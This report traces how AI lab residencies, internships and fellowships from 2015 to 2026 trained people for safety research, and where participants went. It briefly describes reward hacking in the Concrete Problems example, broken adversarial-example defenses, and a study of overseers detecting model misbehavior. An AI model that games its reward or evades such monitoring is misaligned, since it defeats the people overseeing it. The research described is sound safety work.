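# Residencies, internships and fellowships at AI labs as routes into safety research

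## How people enter safety research through a lab

AI companies train outside researchers as well as hiring experienced ones. Since 2015 they have run year-long residencies, internships for doctoral students and, more recently, fellowships devoted to AI safety. Some of their staff also supervise newcomers in programs run by outside organizations. These programs matter to universities, which have traditionally trained researchers and need some of them to stay and teach the next ones. A program may send people, methods and research topics back to universities, or it may mainly help companies find staff.

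In this field, a lab is a company that develops advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind (which Google formed in 2023 from Google Brain and DeepMind), rather than a university research group. Safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intended), robustness (keeping it reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (working out what happens inside it), evaluations (testing what it can and will do) and oversight (supervising it as it works). Capabilities research is meant mainly to make AI systems more capable. The distinction between safety and capabilities research is not always clear.

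### What a newcomer needs

Researchers usually train by doing a PhD, which involves several years of original research under a professor and ends in a thesis. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, students build their reputations by publishing short papers at annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. Other researchers review the submissions, and the organizers reject most of them. A paper's first author has normally done most of the work. When Anthropic launched its fellowship for safety researchers, it wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

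A publication record then helps with the next application. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026), a job posting for doctoral interns, lists papers at major conferences among the experience it prefers. This is a problem for beginners, who need supervision and equipment to write their first paper. The safety fellowships try to let people in earlier. For example, Anthropic now tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning.

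Papers may matter less than who can vouch for the candidate. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews that John Teichman held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS is an independent nonprofit program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. His interviewees trusted direct experience of working with someone, or the word of a respected colleague, more than credentials, interviews or publications. Senior researchers can supervise only a few juniors each, so organizations dread a bad hire and look for people who need little supervision. An assessment from a known safety researcher helps much more than a professor's letter, since professors praise all their students. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, also finds plenty of promising juniors and too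 few people to mentor them.

MATS has an interest in this conclusion because its program supplies such endorsements, and Teichman offers impressions rather than counts. But if he is roughly right, a few months with a lab researcher give a newcomer an endorsement that a good PhD in an unconnected university group may not. They also give the lab time to assess a possible employee.

Training and studying large models also takes computing power, mostly from chips called GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

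It is less clear how much limited computing power holds academics back. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) compares institutions' equipment with their papers on foundation models, the large models that serve many different tasks. The number of GPUs predicted output poorly. Total computing speed predicted it better, particularly for companies, but some institutions with little of it still produced highly cited papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines research on language processing and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

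Much safety research does not require training a large model. According to an earlier Anthropic call for fellows, they mainly use open-source models and public APIs, which let outsiders send queries to a company's model. The current program budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, a large sum for a student but far less than the cost of a frontier model. Some questions can only be studied inside a lab. One example, from Teichman's report, is building safety measures into a commercial model, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or at getting facts right.

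### Four ways in

A residency is a fixed-term paid training post inside a lab. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) describes twelve months of work on Google's own infrastructure, with mentor pairings flexible enough for residents to pursue their own ideas. OpenAI's residency is closer to a job, since residents join active projects as salaried employees and OpenAI presented the program from the start as a pathway to a full-time role. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025), OpenAI seeks people from fields such as physics and neuroscience, not students already doing PhDs in AI.

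A PhD intern stays enrolled at a university and spends a few months at the lab. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* places students with a host team for 12 to 24 weeks. According to Google's fall 2026 posting, the internship cannot convert into a permanent job, and Google prefers students who will return to their degrees.

In a lab fellowship, the lab provides money and mentors but usually does not employ the fellow. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it. OpenAI (2026) offers its safety fellows a stipend, mentoring and API credits, but no access to its internal systems.

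The remaining route is through an outside program, MATS. Its mentors include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, government and nonprofits (MATS, 2026). One mentor listed on its *OpenAI Safety Team* page is an OpenAI scientist who works on interpretability. Mentors meet fellows for at least an hour a week, and MATS's research managers help with planning and stalled projects. Donors fund the program, and MATS tells fellows on its *Frequently asked questions* page to regard their stipend as a private grant from a nonprofit.

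| | Residency | PhD internship | Lab fellowship | Outside program with lab mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The lab | The lab | The lab | A nonprofit, from donations |
| Who employs | The lab | The lab; the student stays enrolled | Usually not the lab | Neither the lab nor MATS; the stipend is a grant |
| How long | 12 months at Google, 6 at OpenAI | 12 to 24 weeks at Google DeepMind | 4 months at Anthropic, nearly 5 at OpenAI | 10 to 12 weeks at MATS, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months |
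| Access to internal models | Through the host team's work | Depends on the project | None at OpenAI; mostly public models at Anthropic | Not part of MATS's offer |
| Who chooses the topic | Resident and mentor at Google; the team's projects at OpenAI | The lab sets priorities; the student matches with a project | The fellow, from mentors' proposals, at Anthropic | Fellow and mentor together |
| Who may publish | Google's residents could; OpenAI announced no general rule | Google's posting sets no rule | Fellows; both labs want a research output | Fellows, with help from MATS |

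Anthropic and OpenAI describe publication or some other research output as an aim of their fellowships, which is weaker than a right to publish whatever the fellow finds. The kind of model access a lab provides also affects whether people can continue their work at a university. A fellow who has learned to work with open models can use the same tools there, but an intern whose project depended on an internal model may have to give up the method when they leave the lab.

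### From 2015 to 2026

- October 2015: Google launches the Google Brain Residency, and the first residents arrive in June 2016.
- June 2016: Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research agenda on accidents in AI systems.
- 2018: OpenAI's Scholars and Fellows programs are under way. Google's residency, which began with 27 people, has by now become the broader Google AI Residency, as Google (2018) reports.
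- 2019: The Google program has grown to nearly 100 residents in nine locations, according to Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*.
- Late 2021: MATS begins, under the name SERI MATS.
- April 2022: The OpenAI Residency takes its first cohort and replaces Scholars and Fellows.
- March 2025: Anthropic begins matching the first cohort of its Fellows Program, a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Later cohorts last four months.
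- 2026: OpenAI announces its Safety Fellowship in April and sets the start for September. MATS adds an autumn cohort as it moves to three a year.

Until MATS began, the programs on this list trained people for AI research in general. Residents could work on safety but didn't have to. General residencies still exist. *Call for Applications* (Ogar, 2025) advertised a 2026 round at OpenAI in which residents again join as full-time employees.

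### What counted as safety

It is hard to decide which early residents and interns did safety research, because "safety" now covers more than it once did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, illustrates the earlier meaning. It discusses accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. *Concrete Problems* offered problems on which people could run experiments, and Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone for that reason.

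The paper uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. Two arise when designers give the robot the wrong goal. It may knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases (a negative side effect), or it may cover a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking). The third, scalable oversight, arises when the designers know what they want but can't practically check often enough. For example, the robot can't ask about every object before throwing it away. The other two concern learning. A robot that experiments with mopping should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and behavior it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

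Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics outside their focus. Several are now treated as part of safety research. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2022 survey in which Hendrycks and colleagues counted monitoring and systemic effects as safety topics. As of 2026, Anthropic's fellowship covers security, interpretability (which developed from "transparency") and model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern. OpenAI's covers ethics, privacy-preserving methods and severe misuse.

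The early Google residents show what difference this makes. Justin Gilmer, one of the first class, co-wrote a paper on a language model whose workings were easier to follow. In 2016 such work was called transparency and considered close to safety; now it is called interpretability and plainly counts as safety research. Augustus Odena, another resident, presented a paper on generating images, co-written with Chris Olah, at a workshop on "adversarial training". The workshop's name might suggest safety, as might Olah's involvement, since he also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, but "adversarial" referred to two networks that train by competing with each other.

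Job titles and mentors' names are not enough to show whether work counts as safety research, so its purpose has to be checked too. Applying the 2026 lists to 2016 would also credit the early programs with safety work that few people called by that name at the time. A middle definition includes interpretability and robustness but leaves out general work on fairness and policy. It covers Gilmer's paper but not Odena's.

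### Return, recruitment and three destinations

A program can contribute people or research to universities. People return to academia when a resident starts a PhD or a former fellow takes a faculty post, and they stay when an intern goes back to finish a degree. The program contributes research when academics use its papers or tools, or study its topics, whoever employs the people who produced the work. Publishing a paper is not enough, since academics may ignore it. Anthropic's fellows, for example, released an open-source tool for tracing some of the steps by which a language model reaches an answer. If university groups use it, the program has contributed methods to academia even if everyone who built the tool now works at a lab.

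Recruitment means that a participant takes a job at a lab, either the host or a competitor. A program can lead to both recruitment and the return of methods.

People can end up at a university, a lab, or somewhere else, such as a nonprofit, a government body or a start-up. The last group is easy to overlook. Meckley wrote that Google's residents had gone on to PhD programs, academia, nonprofits and industry, with many becoming full-time Google researchers, but "industry" could mean a rival lab or a company that builds no advanced models. Universities can also lose students to safety nonprofits rather than to labs.

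Where interns go afterwards also depends on when their destination is recorded. A student can intern at a lab, return to university for two years and then join the lab permanently, so the first destination is a university and the later one is a lab. An intern's return to a degree already under way is also weak evidence that the internship benefited universities, because the intern already planned to return.

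It is harder to establish what would have happened without the program. Google (2017) quotes Melody Guan, a member of the first Brain Residency class, who had meant to do a PhD in statistics and instead enrolled in Stanford's computer science program after her year at Google. She counts as a return to academia, but she had already planned to go to a university. By her own account, the residency changed her subject.

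## The Google Brain Residency

Google Research's 2018 information page, *Google AI Residency Program*, compares the residency to a year in a master's or PhD program in deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The training was general, so residents who worked on safety did so because a mentor or a project led them to it.

### How the year worked

Twenty-seven residents arrived in Mountain View, California, in June 2016. Some were new graduates, with degrees from bachelor's to PhD in subjects as different as computer science and biology. Others had worked in industry for years, according to Dean and Phillips. Google wanted a technical degree or equivalent experience but did not require published research.

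By 2018, residents began with two weeks of company orientation and introductory classes, followed by a week on a short project. Around the same time, they settled on longer projects and mentors. They could pick a project from a prepared list or propose their own. Google assigned mentors to suit the project, and residents could have more than one at a time and change mentors as the work progressed.

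Colin Raffel, who joined the first class straight from a PhD on machine learning and music, wrote in 2017 that his routine had barely changed. He still read papers in the morning, ran experiments for the rest of the day and reported to people who acted as his advisers. But as a student he had spent a lot of time getting the most out of a single GPU, while at Google he could run experiments on dozens or even hundreds. Brain also employed hundreds of people, so whoever wrote the paper he was reading might well sit nearby. A resident who moved on to a university would lose both advantages.

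The program's second class, of 35 residents, started in July 2017. When Google renamed the program, it also opened it to research teams outside Brain, and in 2018 it began placing residents in offices around the world. According to *all-about-ai-residency* (ankitshah009, 2018), a community list of such programs on GitHub, the terms for 2019 were that Google hired residents as full-time employees for a fixed year, with full access to its tools, at nine sites that included Accra, Zürich and Tel Aviv. That November Meckley announced that the next intake could extend their stay to 18 months.

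### What the first class published

In July 2017 Google reported that the first class had published over 30 papers, more than one per resident. It counted 15 at ICLR, 11 at ICML (another main machine learning conference), three at CVPR (computer vision) and two at EMNLP (language processing). It also named five smaller venues, in robotics, evolutionary computing, music, biology and neuroscience, without giving numbers. Another 18 papers were under review.

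That is a lot for a group that included newcomers, but the total mixes different kinds of paper. Google Research's *Google Brain Residency*, a list of 43 publications, has 14 entries for ICLR, six of them workshop papers, which usually face a lower bar than main conference papers. Residents also shared the credit with experienced colleagues, and a senior researcher was the first author of some papers, such as the one on very large networks described below.

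Most of the 43 papers concern general machine learning, including translation, image generation, music and protein structure. Some were important capabilities research. Barret Zoph, a resident, and Quoc Le used one neural network to design others. Another resident, Azalia Mirhoseini, worked with Noam Shazeer and others on the "mixture of experts", a very large network that uses only a few of its parts for each input. According to her Stanford University faculty profile, leading AI models now predominantly use this design. Going by the titles, Justin Gilmer's language-model paper is the only clear piece of safety research among the 43, so the first class probably did far more for capabilities than for safety.

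### The safety papers

Safety work is easier to find from 2018 onward, and much of it is on adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Researchers study them because a system that fails on a tiny, deliberate change may not be reliable in hostile conditions.

Three papers from that year are connected to the residency in different ways. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* was done during the residency, according to an author note. Jacob Buckman, the first author of *Thermometer Encoding*, was a resident at the time and told Google Research that resisting adversarial examples was one of his residency projects. The third paper, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, has no such note. Three of its authors had been in the first class, but their year had ended by the time it appeared, so it is safer to call it the work of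 former residents. Ian Goodfellow, a senior researcher who led a group at Brain working on machine learning security, is an author of all three. Much of the residency's safety research may therefore have depended on one mentor's interests.

#### Testing explanations

*Sanity Checks* is the clearest case of safety research by a resident. It is about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's answer. The simplest kind is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S(x) is the score that the model gives to a class such as "bird" for an image x. It measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. With a good map, an engineer could notice that a model recognizes birds by the branches behind them.

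Nobody knows what the correct saliency map is, so researchers had tended to prefer methods whose maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not require knowing the correct map.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) with random ones, working backward from the layer nearest the output until nothing learned was left. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal as this happens. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labeled "shirt", and trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of those images. Such a network can only memorize, since the labels no longer relate to the pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network that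 learned the true labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

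Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the image, and the other, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image. Their maps still showed a bird after much of the network had been randomized, but they no longer matched the original maps on which pixels counted for or against the answer. The correlation with the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomizing began. Adebayo and colleagues traced the visible bird to the multiplication, which puts the outline of the image back into the map whatever the network has learned. Someone judging by eye could easily accept such a map as an explanation even when the network could no longer recognize birds.

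Other researchers took up the tests. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* presents them as ways to evaluate explanation methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to a new image classifier.

The verdicts on particular methods have held up less well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the first test depend on the data. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A useful map should highlight whichever object the model was trained to name. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, and the tests gave no reason to prefer either. A likely explanation is that a photograph of a single bird leaves a method little else to highlight, so its maps look alike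 whether or not the model has learned anything. This objection doesn't undermine the idea of testing explanations against a randomized model, but it does make a failed test on ordinary photographs weaker evidence against a method than the 2018 results suggested.

#### Defending against adversarial examples

*Thermometer Encoding* fared worse. In it, Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed a defense that replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values, like the marks on a thermometer. In their experiments on four sets of images, networks given this input were consistently more accurate on adversarial examples.

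The defense appeared at ICLR in 2018, and researchers at MIT and Berkeley broke it the same year. An attacker normally uses the gradient to find the most damaging change, but on-off values jump rather than vary smoothly, which leaves no useful gradient to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this by running the network normally and substituting a smooth approximation of the encoding only when they calculated the gradient. Under their attack, the accuracy of the encoding alone fell to 0% on CIFAR, a standard set of small images. Buckman's team had also proposed combining the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network is trained to classify adversarial examples correctly. Another team's version of adversarial training, without the encoding, kept 47% accuracy.

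Other defenses from the same conference failed along with the one from Buckman's team. Athalye and colleagues examined nine and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. They defeated six of these completely and one in part, and released code for all of them. The episode was still useful to universities, because a lab's method gave academics something to test and their attack became public.

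In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues asked why adversarial examples exist. They trained networks on an artificial problem with a known answer. The network had to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point was on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3.

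One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along the sphere they started on, which kept the right answer the same. From points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that this is unavoidable for any model that makes some errors on this problem. If a model correctly classifies a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least half, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which rises only slowly as p approaches 1. With hundreds of dimensions, even a tiny share of errors lies close to almost every point. The only way to make a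 model much more robust here is to reduce its error rate sharply. The proof covers only the spheres, and Gilmer and colleagues left open whether the same holds for photographs.

Residents also worked on two of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had set out in 2016. In 2018 Google described a safe exploration algorithm, developed by the second class of residents, that lets a robot learn while avoiding actions it can't undo. Meckley described a project from the third class on distributional shift, which improved the detection of inputs unlike a model's training data and included a new genomics benchmark. Google's posts listed both projects beside work on fonts, translation and faster training, and safety was a minor part of the program in every year they described.

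### Where the residents went

Google did not publish how many residents went where. In July 2017 it wrote that many of the first class were staying at Brain as full-time employees, and that others were starting PhDs at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley, Cornell, Oxford, New York University, Toronto and Carnegie Mellon. If at least one person went to each, seven or more of the 27 began a PhD, which is a substantial share. The number who stayed at Brain is less clear, since "many" could mean eight people or eighteen. Google named no destinations in its post about the second class.

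Individual careers show the kinds of cases a count would have to handle. The four below were chosen because they differ, so they do not show how common each path was.

Before and during the residency, Raffel planned to do a postdoc, a temporary research post that often leads to a university career, but he decided to stay at Brain as a research scientist. He stayed for the freedom to choose his own topics, the colleagues, the openness about publishing and the computing power. Apart from formal teaching, he saw no real difference between the job and a postdoc. He joined Goodfellow's group, where he expected to mentor residents interested in security, and later wrote *Thermometer Encoding* with Buckman. His residency projects had mostly been about models for sequences, so his move into robustness came with the job at Google. He later took a faculty post, so he would have been counted as a recruit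 in 2017 but as a return to academia in a later count.

Melody Guan left for Stanford in 2017 and has since been first author on safety research at OpenAI. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, develops ways to measure how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehavior from what it does, including the reasoning it writes out before answering. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues released code and much of the test data, so university groups can use a method developed at a lab.

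Guan was interested in AI safety before she arrived at the residency. The Future of Life Institute's *Melody Guan*, a biography from her time as a Harvard student, mentions her interest in the ethics and social effects of AI and describes her as chair of the university's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Neither of her two papers on Google's residency list is about safety. One made a common component of neural networks more efficient to run, and the other improved classification by modeling each person who had labeled the data. The year seems to have given her the technical training for her safety work rather than her interest in the subject.

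Mirhoseini worked at Google Brain, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and is now an assistant professor at Stanford. She also co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that is trying to get AI to design the chips it runs on. Stanford describes her group's aim as scalable and self-improving AI systems. The university gained a professor with years of lab experience, but her field is mainly capabilities research.

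Gilmer is the clearest case of recruitment. His 2018 papers give a Google address, and by then he had moved from language models and chemistry to adversarial examples and saliency maps. As an employee of the lab that had trained him, he did more safety research than most of his class.

### How the program ended

Google does not seem to have announced when or why it closed the residency. In November 2019 Meckley invited applications for a fifth class, to start in 2020, and this may have been the last open call. The list by ankitshah009 includes the program every year from 2018 to 2020 but not afterward, although the list continues to 2023 and includes residencies at OpenAI, Apple and Meta. Volunteers keep the list and could have missed the program one year, but they are unlikely to have missed it three years in a row.

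The pandemic is one possible cause. VentureBeat's *Facebook cancels its 2020-2021 AI Residency program due to coronavirus* quotes a Facebook executive who thought a proper residency could not be run remotely. The same article still listed Google among the companies that offered one, and Google has not given this reason for its own program.

Google now offers the Student Researcher Program, though it has not called this a replacement for the residency. Google DeepMind offers much shorter placements, and only to people enrolled in a degree. Google's 2026 posting for bachelor's and master's students also rules out conversion to a permanent job. More participants should return to universities than after the residency, but only because they are still enrolled. Raffel had finished his PhD when he became a resident. Sara Hooker, who joined in the second class to work on transparency, security and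 privacy, had spent several years in industry and had just taught a machine learning course in Nairobi. Neither would have been eligible for the student program without enrolling in another degree.

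## OpenAI's programs, from Scholars to the Safety Fellowship

OpenAI went further than Google in opening its training to beginners. In March 2018, OpenAI launched the Scholars program for members of groups underrepresented in science and engineering (OpenAI, 2018). The last of its four classes finished in 2021. A parallel program, OpenAI Fellows, trained people OpenAI hoped to hire. Both programs taught AI research in general, as does the residency that replaced them. OpenAI has also paid outsiders specifically for safety research, through a fellowship for graduate students announced in December 2023 and the Safety Fellowship, which began in September 2026.

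### How the Scholars program worked

Residencies already existed in 2018, but they lasted longer and required some machine learning experience. OpenAI also pointed out that many people with families or other obligations couldn't move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Scholars could therefore study from home, as long as they were in a US time zone and had permission to work in the US. They had to be comfortable programming in Python and able to follow introductory articles on calculus and linear algebra. OpenAI hoped that "some of the scholars will join OpenAI" but wanted the program "to improve diversity in the field at large".

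In the first round, each scholar received $7,500 a month for three months, $25,000 in cloud computing credits and at least an hour a week of video calls with a mentor. In return, scholars studied deep learning full time, wrote a weekly blog post and open-sourced a final project. OpenAI (2018) kept the same stipend for the 2019 class. For 2020, OpenAI (2019) raised it to $8,500 a month and added a month to the program. For the last class, which started in October 2020, OpenAI (2020) advertised $10,000 a month for six months.

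| Class | Monthly stipend | Length | Total stipend | Applicants | Scholars who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $7,500 | 3 months | $22,500 | More than 700 | 8 |
| 2019 | $7,500 | 3 months | $22,500 | 550 | 8 |
| 2020 | $8,500 | 4 months | $34,000 | Unknown | 7 |
| 2021 | $10,000 | 6 months | $60,000 | Unknown | 9 |

Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer in the first class, described the program in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018) as "quite unstructured". She wrote her own syllabus, on language processing, and nearly everyone in her class planned more than they could do. Because she worried about having too little data, she made the beginner's mistake of not keeping some out of training to test her model fairly later. By her final project she had no time to collect more. A supervisor following the work closely would probably have caught this. She still thought the summer was worthwhile,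 but wanted OpenAI to do more to prepare scholars for the job market.

Later classes got more help. OpenAI guaranteed everyone in the 2019 class an interview for a full-time job, and it gave the last class a set curriculum, recruiting support and money to attend a conference. OpenAI also raised its entry requirements, requiring two years' experience in software engineering from applicants for 2020. For the last class, it also looked for a strong background in mathematics and expected people to complete an online deep learning course before they started.

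In the first round, in 2018, OpenAI wanted to know why the grant and mentoring would help an applicant "achieve something you couldn't otherwise". It dropped this criterion in later rounds and selected for technical skills, self-motivation, and community building or leadership. The change probably produced stronger classes, but it also made it more likely that some scholars would have entered AI without the program. OpenAI had nearly 70 applicants for each place in 2019, so it could easily have filled the class with people who were already close to entering the field.

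### Safety among the scholars' projects

Scholars had a lot of freedom in what they studied, and none of the interests OpenAI described for the 2018 class were in safety. Christine Payne used a simulated soccer game to study how teammates communicate. Holly Grimm wanted to make art with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Rhodes worked on generating text.

The 2019 class included people with backgrounds in philosophy, cell biology and quantum physics, who worked on topics such as robotics and language processing (OpenAI, 2019). In May, OpenAI (2019) reported that all eight had finished. One project, Janet Brown's, counts as interpretability. She studied networks that generate images, using the techniques of "activation atlases", which map the features a network has learned to recognize.

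The clearest safety work came in 2020, when three of the seven projects OpenAI listed were about interpretability or robustness. Alethea Power analyzed how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, represents grammar. Jorge Orbay tried to measure how interpretable models are after learning to play CoinRun, a simple video game. Pamela Mishkin worked on language models and universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that mislead a model on many inputs. Google's residents had mostly studied adversarial examples in images.

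Mishkin was already interested in safety when the program began. She wrote in *Getting Started @OpenAI* (2020) that she planned to learn how people define and build safe language models, and that she wanted to know what OpenAI meant by "safety". In *OpenAI blog1* (2020), her classmate Kata Slama included interpretability among the ideas that had excited her in her first week, but her final project was about predicting epileptic seizures from brain recordings. As at Google, participants could do safety research if they wanted to, but the program did little to steer them toward it.

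OpenAI (2021) listed "AI safety" among the topics for the 2021 class, along with summarization from human feedback, in which people compare summaries and a model learns to write the kind they prefer. OpenAI uses learning from human feedback to align its models, but the technique also makes them more useful as products, so it is a borderline case of safety research.

The four classes therefore produced at least five safety projects among 32 scholars, or six counting the work on summarization. The number may be higher, because several scholars could have worked on "AI safety" in 2021. Even five of 32 is a much larger share than in Google's first class, which had one clear safety paper among 43 publications. But the scholars' projects only had to be open source, while the Google papers were published, many of them at major conferences. Most scholars were also still learning the subject, so their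 projects are better evidence of their interests than of their contributions to the field.

### Where the scholars went

When the first class finished, OpenAI wrote that all eight were going on to work or teach in machine learning. By October 2018 it had broadened this to "work, teach, or otherwise be involved within deep learning". Both descriptions could cover a job at OpenAI, a job at a bank that uses machine learning, or a university post.

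At least six of the 32 scholars later worked at a lab, five of them at OpenAI. Christine Payne, now Christine McLeavey, had studied physics, neuroscience and medicine and worked as a classical pianist before she became a Scholar and then a Fellow. When OpenAI announced its residency, she was managing its Multimodal team, which works on models that handle more than text. By then Christina Kim, from the 2021 class, was a software engineer on the team that applies OpenAI's models, and Jonathan Ward, another former Scholar and Fellow, was about to return as a researcher on the Alignment team. Pamela Mishkin and Kata Slama, from the 2020 class, also went to work at OpenAI. Both helped write *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the 2022 paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues that introduced InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions.

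The sixth, Kamal Ndousse, went to Anthropic. Ndousse's 2020 Scholars project was about how several AI agents can learn from one another, which was not safety research. But Ndousse later helped write *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's paper on training a model to be harmless with feedback from AI instead of people. The paper's author list, as cited in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), also includes Sam McCandlish, a former OpenAI Fellow, and Azalia Mirhoseini, the former Google resident, so training programs at OpenAI and Google had helped prepare people for safety research at Anthropic.

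No scholar is known to have gone on to a university because of the program. Dolapo Martins, from the first class, was due to start graduate school at the University of Illinois, where she hoped to earn a master's in computer science and a PhD in linguistics, but she had these plans before the program ended. In *OpenAI Scholars 2019* (2019), Mengxin Ji described being a fourth-year doctoral student in resource economics at the University of California, Davis. Munashe Shumba was on leave from his own start-up. The later careers of all three are unclear.

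This count leaves out the other 23 scholars, nearly three quarters of the total, because OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of where its scholars went. Some of them may have joined labs too, but the six known cases are not evidence that most did. OpenAI mentioned McLeavey, Kim and Ward because it was advertising a new route into its own jobs, and Mishkin, Slama and Ndousse are easy to find as authors of well-known papers. A scholar who went on to teach machine learning at a college would be much harder to find.

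### Fellows and residents

OpenAI was open about wanting to hire its Fellows. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) gave priority to applicants who could join full time afterward and told anyone in the middle of a degree to apply for an internship instead. Fellows spent two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months carrying out the proposal on one of OpenAI's teams. Their pay matched that of selective Bay Area software internships.

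The first class had six Fellows. Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, reported that all of them had written or contributed to papers and that "a number of" them had joined OpenAI. The second class also had six Fellows, and OpenAI hired all of them (OpenAI, 2019). This was the highest placement rate of any class in OpenAI's early programs, but it partly reflects how OpenAI chose the class. People who wanted to return to a university were unlikely to apply, and OpenAI gave lower priority to those who did.

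Little of the Fellows' work was on safety. Schiavo and colleagues gave generative models, robotics and multi-agent systems as examples of research areas. In the first class, McCandlish found that the tradeoff between how much experience a system needs and how long its training takes was predictable. Yilun Du's main aim was to make a type of model that can generate images easier to train and scale up. OpenAI quotes him as finding that these models also performed well on data unlike their training data, which is related to the problem of distributional shift.

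OpenAI released part of the Fellows program's introductory curriculum as *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a set of tutorials, exercises and example code for reinforcement learning. University teachers with no connection to OpenAI could assign it to their classes.

Three of the seven mentors for the 2020 Scholars had themselves come through the 2018 programs: Christine Payne, Karl Cobbe and Johannes Otterbach. Payne supervised a safety project on grammar in GPT-2, and Cobbe supervised one on CoinRun. OpenAI's own programs therefore got some of the teaching that a university might have hoped to get from a returning researcher.

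When OpenAI merged the two programs into its residency, it said they had led to more than 20 full-time hires over three years, or one in six of its technical staff. That implies a technical staff of a little over 120. The two Fellows classes of 2018 account for at most 12 of the hires. The others came from the Scholars program or later groups of Fellows, so OpenAI may well have hired more scholars than these five.

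The residency is closer to the Fellows program than to Scholars. OpenAI still promised a special effort to hear from underrepresented groups, but it no longer reserved places for them. It offered help with immigration and relocation, whereas Scholars had needed permission to work in the United States. It set up separate tracks for software engineers and for researchers from other sciences. Granted AI, a directory of funding, lists a resident's compensation as $210,000. Even if that is an annual rate, a resident would receive $105,000 for six months, well above the $60,000 that the last Scholars received for the same period.

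Whether residents do safety research depends mostly on which team takes them. OpenAI designed the program to lead to a job at the company, so it is unlikely to supply researchers to universities.

### A fellowship for students who stayed at university

The Superalignment Fellowship, by contrast, was a grant for graduate students. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in mid-2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That December, the team and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, announced $10 million in grants. *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to university groups, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for the one-year fellowship, worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

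OpenAI ran the program, but at least half of the money came from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Futures, according to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

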